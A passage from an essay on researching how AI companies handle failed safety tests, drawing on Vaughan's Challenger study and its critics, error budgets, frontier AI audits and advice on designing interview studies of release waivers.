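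The chatbot company's waivers could follow the same pattern. Suppose the limit is one dangerous answer per 1,000 test questions, and the five waivers allow 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3. If each waiver cites the previous release and the lack of complaints about it, every step will look small, even though the last release gives three times as many dangerous answers as the limit allows. A researcher could see this by reading the waivers in date order, but not by counting them.

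### Criticisms of Vaughan's account

Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. In a hostile review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues that this conclusion excuses the managers. If the rules allowed them to risk seven lives without telling senior officials about the engineers' objections, he writes, they should have broken the rules. He also complains that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to launch.

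Allinson also criticizes the risk assessments, using arguments from Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission. The O-rings weren't meant to erode at all, so a flight that survived some erosion didn't demonstrate a safety margin. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman used past performance to estimate it at about 1 in 100.

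These are good arguments about whether the decision was defensible, but they don't undermine Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules. Managers could have followed the rules even if, as Allinson argues, the rules were terrible.

Another criticism concerns the managers' motives. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares Vaughan's account with a book by Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch, who refused to sign the recommendation to go ahead. McDonald writes that during a private discussion at Thiokol, an executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. The post concludes that executives put business before safety.

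McDonald wasn't part of that private discussion and pieced it together from people who were. Vaughan argues that the pressure worked through assumptions everyone shared rather than through a deliberate gamble. Her argument is convincing for the years when engineers and managers agreed, but less so for the last evening, when executives overruled an explicit recommendation from their own engineers.

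Vaughan and her critics also disagree about whether the engineers unanimously opposed the launch. Allinson says they did. According to Vaughan, some of the 15 working engineers on the conference call favoured it, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed it. She used transcripts from all 34 participants, so her version is better supported. She and Allinson may be counting different engineers, and some who favoured launching may have kept quiet.

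When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, they offered mostly minor corrections. But she blamed the system, and many of them had reason to welcome that. Only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets."

In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing. *System Effects* reports that the investigation board traced both accidents to the same features of NASA's organisation, including the normalization of deviance. That finding supports Vaughan's theory, but it isn't independent evidence, because Vaughan wrote a chapter of the board's report.

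Kroll and colleagues apply the Challenger case to AI, arguing that employees need protection, standing and a real chance of changing the decision, as well as permission to object. They warn that documentation can become a ritual, and that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. They suggest a partial remedy, the "error budget" that large internet companies use for reliability. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate before they delay new features. They can usually still overrule the limit, but have to explain why in a written review afterwards. Their argument draws on other industries and isn't new evidence about how AI companies decide, but a rule like the error budget would leave the kind of record a researcher needs.

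### What other methods add

Observation lets a researcher see what people do, including things they would never think to mention. Vaughan couldn't observe NASA before the accident, but she later combined observation with interviews at four air traffic control facilities, which Vaughan (2024) describes as her "negative case", an organisation that mostly gets things right. But people may behave better while someone is watching, and an observer can easily miss rare events. If the chatbot team's six failed tests fell at random through the year, an observer who stayed eight weeks would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

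A survey can show how common a practice is. For example, researchers who interviewed developers who reuse models then ran a survey and analyzed incidents. A survey's main weakness is that some people don't reply. Suppose a researcher invites 400 engineers, 100 answer, and 30 of those have seen a manager waive a failed test. That is 30% of the respondents, but the share of all 400 could be anything from 7.5% to 82.5%, depending on the 300 who didn't answer. Respondents may also mean different things by "waive", as NASA and the commission did, and a questionnaire gives them little chance to explain.

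Auditors can ask for documents that a company would never show an academic, such as the full list of planned releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the most advanced AI companies that use internal records and staff interviews. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance, and the top two levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026. The paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking, that auditors may depend on the companies that pay them, and that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

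Incident investigators often have the most power to obtain evidence. The Challenger commission could demand every document about the boosters and require people to testify. But investigators arrive after the harm, and knowing the outcome affects where they look. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, the only charts the commission had examined. Vaughan later found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts, where they were a routine phrase. An investigator who finds that a requirement was waived before an accident should also look at the waivers for releases that caused no trouble. Investigators can also be short of time. The commission had three months and searched its archive by keyword, while Vaughan took about nine years.

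### Designing a new interview study

An interviewer will learn more by asking "What happened the last time a release failed a safety test?" than by asking "What do you do when a release fails?" People tend to answer the general question with the official procedure, while the specific one produces a date, a result and the names of those present, all of which the researcher can check. The interviewer should ask about the most recent failure rather than the most memorable one, which was probably unusual. If four colleagues describe the same release, the researcher should count the decision once.

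Documents help most if the interviewer reads them beforehand and brings them to the interview, as the researchers in Brazil did with episodes from their project's history. It's best to ask for the participant's own account before showing them the test report, so that they don't repeat what it says instead of what they remember. If the company won't release its files, participants can at least check dates in their own calendars during the interview.

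The sample should include people who objected to a decision and colleagues who supported it. The Challenger commission heard from managers who had wanted to launch, but it got a lopsided picture of the working engineers because it called only those who had objected. The sample should also include people who have left the company. They may speak more freely, although some will have a grievance or a confidentiality agreement, and their knowledge goes out of date. It also helps to interview someone from every group involved. The Challenger conference call linked three locations, and participants did not learn what had happened at the other two until they read Vaughan's draft.

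Researchers should report how many people they invited, how many took part and how many were asked each question. "Five of 20 participants described a waived test" suggests a minority, but if the interviewer ran short of time and asked only eight of them about it, the five were most of those asked.

Finally, researchers should publish the interview guide, including follow-up questions, along with a description of any documents they showed participants and the month of each interview. Readers can then see whether the participant or the interviewer first brought up waivers, and another team can ask the same questions after the company changes its rules. Confidentiality may prevent researchers from publishing transcripts, but it is rarely a reason to withhold the questions.
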